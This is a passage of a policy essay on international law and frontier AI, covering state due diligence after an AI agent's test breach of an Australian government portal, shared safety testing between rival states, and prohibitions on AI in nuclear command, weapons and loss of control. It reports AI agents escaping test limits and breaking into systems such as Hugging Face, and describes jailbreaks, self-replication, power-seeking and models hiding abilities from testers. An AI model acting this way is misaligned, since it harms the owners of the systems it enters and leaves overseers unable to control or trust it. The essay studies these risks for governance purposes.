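The Medicare breach almost certainly caused too little harm to meet any of these thresholds. *Trail Smelter* required serious consequences. The Commission's 2001 articles set the threshold at "significant" harm, which the commentary explains as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of international law on cyber operations by a group of independent experts, requires "serious adverse consequences" before a state must act against an operation from its territory. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Australia had to investigate, and Gallagher asked for the data to be moved off an outdated system, but Marles called the impact minor.

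A court can also consider the harm that a risk could have caused. Under *Pulp Mills*, the duty to assess a project beforehand depends on the harm it may do. The Commission's articles cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. An agent that could break into government servers, and had fewer safeguards than a public model, could have done much more damage elsewhere. Australia would have a better argument about inadequate precautions than about the files themselves, but only if the duty of assessment extends to software tests. No international court has decided whether it does.

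Australia would still have to show that the United States knew or should have known of the danger. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The standard may differ in other fields, but ignorance is rarely a complete defence if the state ignored obvious signs. On 18 June the Hugging Face attack was more than three weeks away, and even OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done in Australia. No published account suggests that American officials knew.

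OpenAI's knowledge in August does not automatically count as the government's either. This is awkward because the company could have given Australia a useful warning almost a month earlier, yet under the law of state responsibility the government is not responsible for that delay. It also means that a government that asks its developers few questions will usually be liable for less.

By the time of the breach in New South Wales, the United States had official and public reports of agents that had escaped the limits of a test, so it could no longer call such an accident unforeseeable. It is harder to say what it should have done. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests and had an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. A government would have a good claim to due diligence if it checked that every developer had such precautions, and a weaker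 one if it didn't check.

### Which states accept due diligence in cyberspace

Since 2019 dozens of governments have published their views on how international law applies to computer networks, and due diligence is one of their clearest disagreements. The Netherlands regards it as a separate obligation, so a state that fails to act on a cyberattack from its territory may break the law even if it had no part in the attack. Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Costa Rica also treat due diligence as law. The African Union's 2024 common position does too, which greatly increases the number and geographical range of states that hold this view.

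The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and acceptance as law (opinio juris) needed to make due diligence a general obligation under international law. Britain said the same year that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace, and noted that states had described the equivalent UN norm as non-binding. Israel and New Zealand had expressed similar doubts in 2020. Russia and China accepted the non-binding norm in 2015, but neither has made clear whether it considers itself legally bound to exercise due diligence.

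Australia is between the two camps. Its published position is that a state "should" take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. Even if Australia meant this as law, it would not cover the Medicare breach well, because only states and other subjects of international law can commit an internationally wrongful act, and the breach was a private company's accident.

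The sceptics are right that little practice supports a rule specific to cyberspace, but they need to explain why cyberspace requires its own rule. The court in *Corfu Channel* spoke of every state's obligation, and nobody thinks that a state may knowingly shelter people who are attacking its neighbour just because the attackers use a new technology. The British argument from the UN norm is also incomplete, because states can endorse a voluntary norm that overlaps with an existing duty.

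This legal argument is respectable, but it will not bind the United States in practice if the United States rejects it. An American objection also weighs heavily against any claim of general practice in frontier AI. Australia's conduct in 2026 did not help to change this. Albanese complained to Altman, and his government proposed to regulate companies. If Australia had also told the United States that Washington was legally responsible for supervising OpenAI, even without asking for compensation, that would have been some evidence that Australia believed the duty exists. But Australia has many reasons to avoid such a quarrel with its main ally over a statistics portal.

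### The claim that states must already regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already places a much larger obligation on states, which is to regulate AI to reduce the chance of human extinction.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden start from the warnings of many AI experts that the chance of AI killing everyone is not trivial, and from the fact that existing regulation mostly addresses lesser problems, such as privacy and consumer safety. They then invoke the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone measures to prevent grave and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They classify this as a general principle of international law, a source of law distinct from treaties and custom. They also rely on the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats to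 their lives, including threats from private parties. If precaution informs that duty, a government cannot wait for proof that AI will kill everyone before it regulates the companies building it.

This argument avoids several of the obstacles in the Medicare case. It does not require anyone to have suffered harm already. It makes the government responsible for its own inaction, so nobody has to attribute a company's conduct to the government. It also largely avoids the dispute over whether a state owes human-rights duties to people abroad, which the United States generally denies. An AI system that could kill everyone could kill Americans too, so the American government's duty to its own population would be enough. The treaty basis is less complete for China, which signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

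The claim about precaution is the weakest step. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states endorsed a precautionary "approach" to the environment, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A few years later, the European Communities defended its ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones at the World Trade Organization by arguing that the precautionary principle was already a rule of customary law. The United States replied that it was only an approach, and Canada called it an emerging principle. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the organisation's Appellate Body declined to decide the principle's legal status.

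Later judges have been somewhat more favourable to precaution. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The International Court of Justice said in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting a treaty, but did not reverse the burden of proof. In its climate opinion, the court used precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules. None of these decisions establishes a free-standing duty to regulate every technology that might be catastrophic.

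Calling precaution a general principle of law doesn't solve this problem, because a general principle still needs recognition by the community of nations, even though it doesn't need the same record of practice as a custom. The European Union has written precaution into its founding treaties. The United States has accepted it for particular subjects, such as fish stocks that cross between national waters and the high seas, but has resisted it as a general rule. These examples support a principle that states adopt field by field, and states have not yet adopted it for AI.

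The principle is also vague about what a government must do. Under the Rio wording, a government could say that voluntary testing is the only cost-effective measure. A version that required developers to prove their models safe would be far more onerous, and few states have accepted such a version for anything. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American law professor Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids regulation as well as inaction, since both carry risks. For example, slowing AI development might delay life-saving treatments. Supporters of precaution can reply that a delayed treatment may still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good answer, but it depends on how much present benefit people ought to give up for a small reduction in extinction risk. Governments disagree deeply about this, so the claimed obligation is not a minimal norm, even if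 it is law.

A more modest argument does not need an independent precautionary principle. The seabed chamber also held that precaution is part of due diligence, so a state falls short if it disregards plausible indications of risk. Together with the Commission's inclusion of low-probability disasters, this suggests that a state that accepts a general duty of due diligence would have to investigate warnings of an AI catastrophe and respond reasonably. The International Court of Justice could rely on climate reports whose summaries governments had approved line by line, but no assessment of the chance of extinction from AI has comparable standing. A state could therefore investigate, decide that the risk was remote, and still have acted diligently.

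### A duty to stop known harm and help the injured state

Rival states might accept a much more limited rule. A state that learns that an AI system run from its territory is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm in another state would take reasonable steps to stop it. It would also help the injured state, if asked, to find out what the system did and repair the damage. The rule would not require a government to monitor all AI activity, regulate models in advance or pay compensation.

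The new rule would still fill a gap in the UN cyber norms. The norm on territory covers internationally wrongful acts, and the strongest norm on assistance covers critical infrastructure. An accident caused by a private company's agent at an ordinary government office may fall outside both. The new rule should cover harm whether or not anyone intended it. It should also treat a government as knowing about the harm once it receives a credible message from the victim, so that the government can't ignore the message and then claim it didn't know.

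The rule would have changed little in the Medicare case. The harm was probably too small for the rule to apply, and the breach was over long before any official knew about it. OpenAI also offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence without an order from the US government. The rule would matter more if an agent were still active, as at Hugging Face over three days in July, or if a company refused to hand over its records, since only the state where the company operates can readily compel it to release them. Like a duty to notify, the rule would work much better alongside a domestic reporting law.

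Every state could expect some benefit, but the burden would fall unequally. The United States would have many agents to stop and Australia very few, which American officials may see as a reason to refuse. But agents run from China and elsewhere could also harm American hospitals and companies, and an American request for help would be more persuasive if the United States had answered such requests itself. Australia's plan for a regulator that can impose significant penalties also suggests that a government dissatisfied with American supervision may try to supervise American companies itself, which American officials would probably like less than accepting the duty.

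As with notification, states would have few disputes over values if they defined serious harm in technical terms, and they would not have to agree about the precautionary principle. They could also leave the legal status of due diligence open. The United States could help an injured state while maintaining that it has no general obligation to do so. This would make the rule easier to adopt, but American compliance would then contribute little to customary law.

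A state could cheat more easily on one half of the rule than on the other. A government that requests assistance can tell whether it received an answer, because the request and any reply are dated. It is much harder to establish what a state knew, as with late notices of accidents, and the records that would show this are probably on that state's own territory. In *Corfu Channel*, the court could infer what Albania knew because Albania had lookout posts above the strait. A government has no similar way to know what happens on a company's servers unless it has required the company to report.

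A state that helps its rival without getting help in return loses little more than staff time, though it may have to interrupt a test. The larger danger is that the rival will use its request for assistance to learn about an unreleased model. As with an accident notice, the assisting state can withhold most of what the rival wants to know by sharing only the records of what the agent did on the victim's computers. But a government that had sent the agent deliberately would have a strong reason to deny knowing about it.

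## Shared testing and safety research between rivals

Governments can also help each other before an AI accident happens by sharing what they know about testing models and keeping them under control. Rivals can share many test methods with little risk. Test results are harder to share because the recipient often can't check them, and letting a rival examine an unreleased model is riskier than sharing either.

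### The network of government institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023. A year later, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to its mission statement (2024). By December 2025, the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. That month, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

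China is not a member, but Chinese research bodies launched a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

The network ran its first joint test in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The institutes tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025. Testers gave Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Another AI model graded the answers, and people reviewed them. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, though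 the gap depended on the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language, so the institutes still needed human reviewers.

Anyone could download the models in these two exercises, so no member had to give another access to anything secret. The British and American institutes went further together, testing OpenAI's o1 model for skill in hacking, biology and software development before the full version was released in December 2024. It solved 45 per cent of forty public hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best model they compared it with. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the Second World War, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what rivals would accept.

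The network completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, record what was done and get a model to show its full ability. Canada's institute has separately argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold sensitive details, such as questions from tests of weapons knowledge and jailbreaks that worked.

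### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined what a government might give away by working with a rival. They took four areas of technical work:

- Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it.
- Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, for example of an AI incident.
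- Infrastructure is shared computers and software.
- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

For each area they considered four risks, and their reasoning comes out roughly as follows.

| | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Unlikely, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if states check only claims they already know about | Inspectors may see a data centre's equipment and security | A hidden "backdoor" could let a state fake compliance |
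| **Protocols** | Very little risk | Very little risk | Little, if states avoid sensitive subjects | No direct route, but states may bend standards to their own advantage |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible, because general tools have many uses | Possible, but every partner gets the same tools | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse computers or tamper with software |
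| **Evaluations** | Little direct effect | Techniques for bringing out a model's abilities also improve it | High for hacking, low for bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against any of the four. Evaluations are harder partly because testers try to find the most a model can do, and a government that shares a better technique for doing this improves its rival's models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

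These ratings are judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits. By the researchers' own account, verification looks much riskier than protocols. To counter backdoors, they propose developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws. That seems sensible for software, but it would work less well for equipment inside a secret data centre.

The differences within each area may matter more than those between areas. The network used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot software to run its first joint test. Both count as infrastructure, yet sharing them probably reveals no secrets. Two rivals could also safely swap tests for false or biased answers, but a test of whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid may require knowledge of the grid's weaknesses. A government therefore has to decide item by item what to share.

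Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017, Americans writing AI safety papers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

### The Singapore Consensus of 2026

Chinese and American specialists also met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 to discuss research priorities. More than a hundred people from thirteen countries contributed to the resulting document, the 2026 Singapore Consensus. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. The list of contributors includes nobody from the American institute.

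The contributors call some research an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors can share it with minimal downside. They compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share despite being competitors. Their examples include some verification methods and evaluations, risk management standards, and thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. One such threshold might be a model's ability to substantially help someone plan a cyberattack. They also see a shared interest in preventing misuse of openly released models, because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

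The document leaves out AI policy and single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars, and it excludes sensitive intellectual property from the areas of mutual interest. It does not commit any government to anything. It is also not independent support for the 2025 ratings, because Bucknall and several of his co-authors, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to both. It does show that specialists from leading Chinese and American companies can agree on a list of problems, though agreeing on which solutions to share would be considerably harder.

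### Why a state might want its rival's AI to be safe

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence: one state might overtake the other, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. A state that overtakes its rival benefits, but if a system far more capable than people escaped human control, it would hardly matter which country had built it. No state gains from such an accident in a rival's laboratory, so each has a selfish reason to help the other prevent one.

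The United States followed similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

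The argument applies only to failures that would spread. If a Chinese army's AI system sent its own supply trucks to the wrong town, some American officers would welcome the mistake. The argument also requires governments to believe that losing control of AI is a real possibility. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that future AI capabilities are highly uncertain, and a government that considers the danger remote will see little reason to share anything with a rival. But milder failures can also cross borders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that Chinese developers also use.

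A more difficult objection is that safety methods often make AI systems more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This can make the main model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model about a hundred times its size without this training.

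The Singapore Consensus similarly describes concerns about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of AI agents, so better safety would lead companies to use more of them. Armies would presumably respond in the same way, since officers have good reason to want systems that reliably follow orders.

An example with invented numbers shows when a state should share a safety method that also helps its rival compete. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance, in state A's estimate, that state B will lose control of its AI and do A 1,000 units of harm. A method that halves this chance prevents 10 units of harm to A on average. If sharing it also strengthens B as a competitor, and this does A 4 units of harm, A should still share it. But B may feel safer and move faster. If that raises the chance back to 1.8 per cent, the method prevents only 2 units of harm on average, which is less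 than the 4 units that sharing does, so A should not share it.

Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is therefore safer than sharing a training method. A bad result gives the recipient a reason to slow down, and the test does not fix the model. Sharing a test still carries some risk, because a state that wants a model with the dangerous ability could use the test to measure its progress.

### American restrictions in November 2026

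A week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI, according to VOA. In the four days before the meeting, the United States took two steps to keep AI technology from its rivals.

On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories call protecting their AI supply chains "a shared endeavor" and plan working groups, including one on security and resilience. Six of the ten also belong to the network of institutes. The declaration uses Trump's term "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, means "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

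The declaration does not mention safety tests, but its definition of sensitive technology includes knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. A technique for bringing out a model's hacking ability could fit that definition, while a test for biased answers almost certainly would not. The declaration's objections are to theft and illicit or unauthorised transfer, so governments could still approve an exchange. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA reported.

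The next day, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts using them for such customers.

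Testing a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than this, so the rule should not prevent modest joint tests. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a large shared research centre as a possible form of cooperation, and the rule would seriously hinder such a centre if Chinese companies used it. The rule also removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of powerful models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That probably changes little, because the government had never enforced the control and companies guard their best weights anyway.

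The restrictions affect partners as well as rivals. Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November, and from 19 November most advanced chips sent there required an American licence, because the US government saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates and makes it harder for Israeli companies to get their chip designs manufactured, as Holland & Knight point out. Both countries had also signed the declaration.

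China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI safety on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. Rivals can evidently talk about safety while restricting trade, though the restrictions make joint research harder.

### Sharing methods, results and models

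The four questions give different answers for test methods, test results and access to models.

Both sides gain from exchanging test methods, because a fault that one state learns to detect in its own models may also exist in its rival's. Some tests, however, involve disputed values. A 2024 Chinese standard requires chatbot developers to test for violations of "core socialist values", among other risks, and American officials would not adopt that requirement. A test of whether an agent leaves the network it is allowed to use raises no such dispute.

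A state can try out the methods its rival shares, but cannot tell whether the rival has kept better ones back. The recipient might also let its developers train their models on the test questions, which would raise the models' scores without making them safer. The sender can guard against this by keeping some questions secret. A sender that shares only ordinary tests loses little if the rival gives nothing useful in return, but it could lose a great deal by sharing tests that contain weapons knowledge or advanced ways of bringing out a model's abilities.

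Test results can warn other states of a dangerous ability before it becomes widespread, but states also use them to compete. In September 2025 the American institute published tests of models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, using weights it had downloaded. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Chinese officials could also use the finding about malicious instructions, but they are unlikely to welcome it alongside the results on government narratives and a warning against foreign AI.

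Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on an openly released model. With a closed model, other states would have to trust the government that reports the result, and a false report could go undetected for years. A rival could also gain an advantage by claiming to have found no weaknesses in its own model while learning how to attack an honest state's model from that state's reports of how someone got round its safeguards. States should therefore start by sharing test results from openly released models, and describe the weaknesses of closed ones only in general terms.

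Access to a closed model would solve much of this problem, because outsiders could check the reported results. It would also raise few disputes about values. However, the state whose developer provides access takes most of the risk. If testers can only send questions to the model, the developer can record them all but cannot see what the testers later do with the answers. The testers could use the answers to train a competing model, or find a weakness, keep quiet about it and exploit it in a crisis. If the testers obtained the model's weights, the developer could never get them back.

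Rivals could instead agree on a set of tests and each run them on its own models. Bucknall and colleagues call this parallel work coordination, as opposed to collaboration, in which the parties work jointly. Coordination reveals much less, but each state has to rely on the other's word. The researchers mention early prototypes of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. A mature version might let a rival run a secret test on a secret model and learn only the score. Both states would first have to trust the equipment, and developers would have to accept outside testing, voluntarily or by law.

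## Prohibitions: nuclear launch, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control

Rules on warnings, assistance and shared tests let each state build whatever AI it likes, while prohibitions take away some of that freedom. How readily states accept a prohibition depends largely on how much they wanted what it forbids. The United States and China have both endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which requires them to give up almost nothing. Neither has come close to accepting a limit on how powerful a model its companies may train.

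### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He called human control a basic principle to build from, and said he had no assurance that President-elect Donald Trump would act on it.

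Leaders easily accept a ban on automated nuclear launch because they don't want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. They are tempted to automate mainly because they fear that an enemy's first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter in the 1980s, a system meant to launch the remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker.

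The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. A future officer might get a similar warning from an AI system, with plausible reasons attached, and have ten minutes to respond. A human would still decide, but might have no good grounds for disagreeing. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that there is little data for training or checking such systems, and that people under pressure may trust a machine's advice because it seems more objective than their own.

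In December 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to cover more of the process. Its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that rule out launch decisions by AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it.

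Their stated reasons had little to do with human control itself. Britain, France and the United States complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, repeated their commitment to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording covers more than the Biden-Xi statement because it includes the information leaders receive. According to RSIS, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, and Pakistan said the resolution overlooked other nuclear risks from AI. In October 2026 India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, as The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reported.

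Several governments voted against a rule that they say they already follow, which is unusual in customary law. Their practice may well be general, though outsiders cannot check it, but acceptance as law (opinio juris) is missing. Britain, France and the United States spoke of a commitment and did not mention a legal duty. They were clearly aware of how custom forms, because the same statement denied that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes at all to customary law.

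Non-nuclear states have kept pressing the issue. In early December 2026, at a conference to review the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called for full human control and warned against AI in nuclear command, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Military decisions in general

Trump and Xi may have gone further than Biden and Xi when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the public evidence is weaker. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

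The Chinese account does not mention this agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Global Times reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. This is one leader's proposal about AI in general, and it does not mention weapons. In 2024 each government published the same specific point about nuclear weapons, whereas the 2026 claim about military decisions rests on a television interview with a finance minister.

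Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a person to approve each shot, because a person would be too slow. Navies would have to switch off this automatic mode if humans must be involved in "any" military decision and "involved" means approving each shot, but they could keep it if the rule covers only "major" actions. Neither leader has explained which he meant, and it is hard to believe either agreed to weaken his own fleet.

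On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a phrase Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used together in 1985. But Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Nine months earlier, the United States and China had refused to endorse a much more detailed text. The February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, produced a non-binding declaration that called for humans to remain accountable for AI weapons, for clear chains of command, and for openness about oversight where possible. Only 35 of the more than 80 countries there endorsed it, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which cites Reuters.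 Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among those that did. Officials told Reuters that governments feared falling behind rivals who accepted fewer limits.

Fear of falling behind is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the declaration was not binding. Politics probably mattered as much. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at the first of these summits, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the Biden administration endorsed a longer document that included human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later Xi joined Biden in affirming human control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan declined to speak for China. Perhaps China objected to the rest of the Seoul document, or to the forum. Either way, it accepted a single sentence after refusing a longer document that contained much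 the same idea. This supports the lesson from the UN cyber talks that negotiators should keep minimal norms separate from everything else.

The American position then hardened under Trump. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control of the technology (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Assembly passed the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, and China did not vote against it.

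A ban on autonomous weapons would require military powers to give up much more than any of these statements, because they are building such weapons and expect to use them. States have discussed them at the UN since 2014. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition only in September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November they agreed to keep talking, but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

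### Biological and chemical weapons

Terrorists who want a biological weapon have mostly lacked the skill to make one. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo, but it used a strain meant for vaccines and nobody fell ill. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with sarin, a nerve gas. An AI model that spotted the mistake with the anthrax might have made the 1993 attack far worse.

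Every government has reason to fear non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and rival governments have already written a rule against helping them. The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, shortly after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution bars states from supporting such actors. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against these attempts and any help with them, and to control the relevant materials through security measures, border checks and export licences. Each state reports on its progress to a committee of the Council.

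The resolution does not require any state to give up its own weapons, which made it easy for the nuclear powers to support. It binds every UN member because the Council adopted it under the part of the UN Charter that deals with threats to peace. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone. A similar resolution on AI would take effect without years of ratification, but either the United States or China could veto it.

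Resolution 1540 may already cover part of the problem. A company that knowingly helped terrorists design a weapon with its model would be assisting them, and states must have laws against that. But the resolution was not written with AI in mind, and it does not clearly require a government to act when a company releases a model that would help anyone who asked. An AI version could require states to have powerful models tested before release for whether they can give this kind of help, make developers fix the problems found, and protect the weights of dangerous models from theft.

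Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Neither government appears to have published such a protocol. The article says that almost no government disputes the biological and chemical danger. That is plausible, but governments may still disagree about who should pay to reduce it.

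The prohibition would mainly burden companies that release their models openly. A closed model can refuse to answer, and its developer can watch for suspicious requests. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can train it further until it stops refusing. A strict rule would therefore forbid the open release of any model with dangerous biological skills, however useful it was for medicine. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and poorer countries rely on such models because they are cheap and nobody can cut off access. Many governments would see an American proposal to restrict these models as an attempt to protect American companies.

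States would also have to decide how much help an AI model may give someone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction, since even a textbook or a search engine helps a little. The usual method is to compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet, and measure how much further the first group gets with a suitable laboratory task. States could agree on this method publicly but keep the test questions secret, because the questions themselves would be useful to a terrorist.

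### Red lines on what AI systems do

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for international "red lines" that would prohibit specified AI capabilities, behaviours or uses. They wanted these in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. In early December 2026 no agreement on red lines was close.

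The 2025 call did not list the red lines. This probably made it easier to sign, but a government could not have adopted it as it stood. Chinese and Western scientists had drawn up a list in Beijing in March 2024 that included help with weapons of mass destruction and the four lines below. The middle column gives suggested definitions that a state could apply.

| Proposed line | A workable definition | Would other states notice a breach? |
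|---|---|---|
| **Self-replication** | A model copies its weights to computers outside its operator's control and starts running there. | Sometimes, if a copy attacks someone or the owner of the computers finds it. |
| **Power-seeking** | None for the whole idea. An agent that obtains money, accounts or computing power without authorisation would cover part of it. | Rarely, unless it takes them from someone outside the company. |
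| **Autonomous cyberattack** | An agent enters or damages a computer system without permission, and nobody ordered it to. | The victim often would, but might not know whose agent it was. |
| **Hiding abilities from testers** | A model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. | Almost never. Even the developer may not know. |

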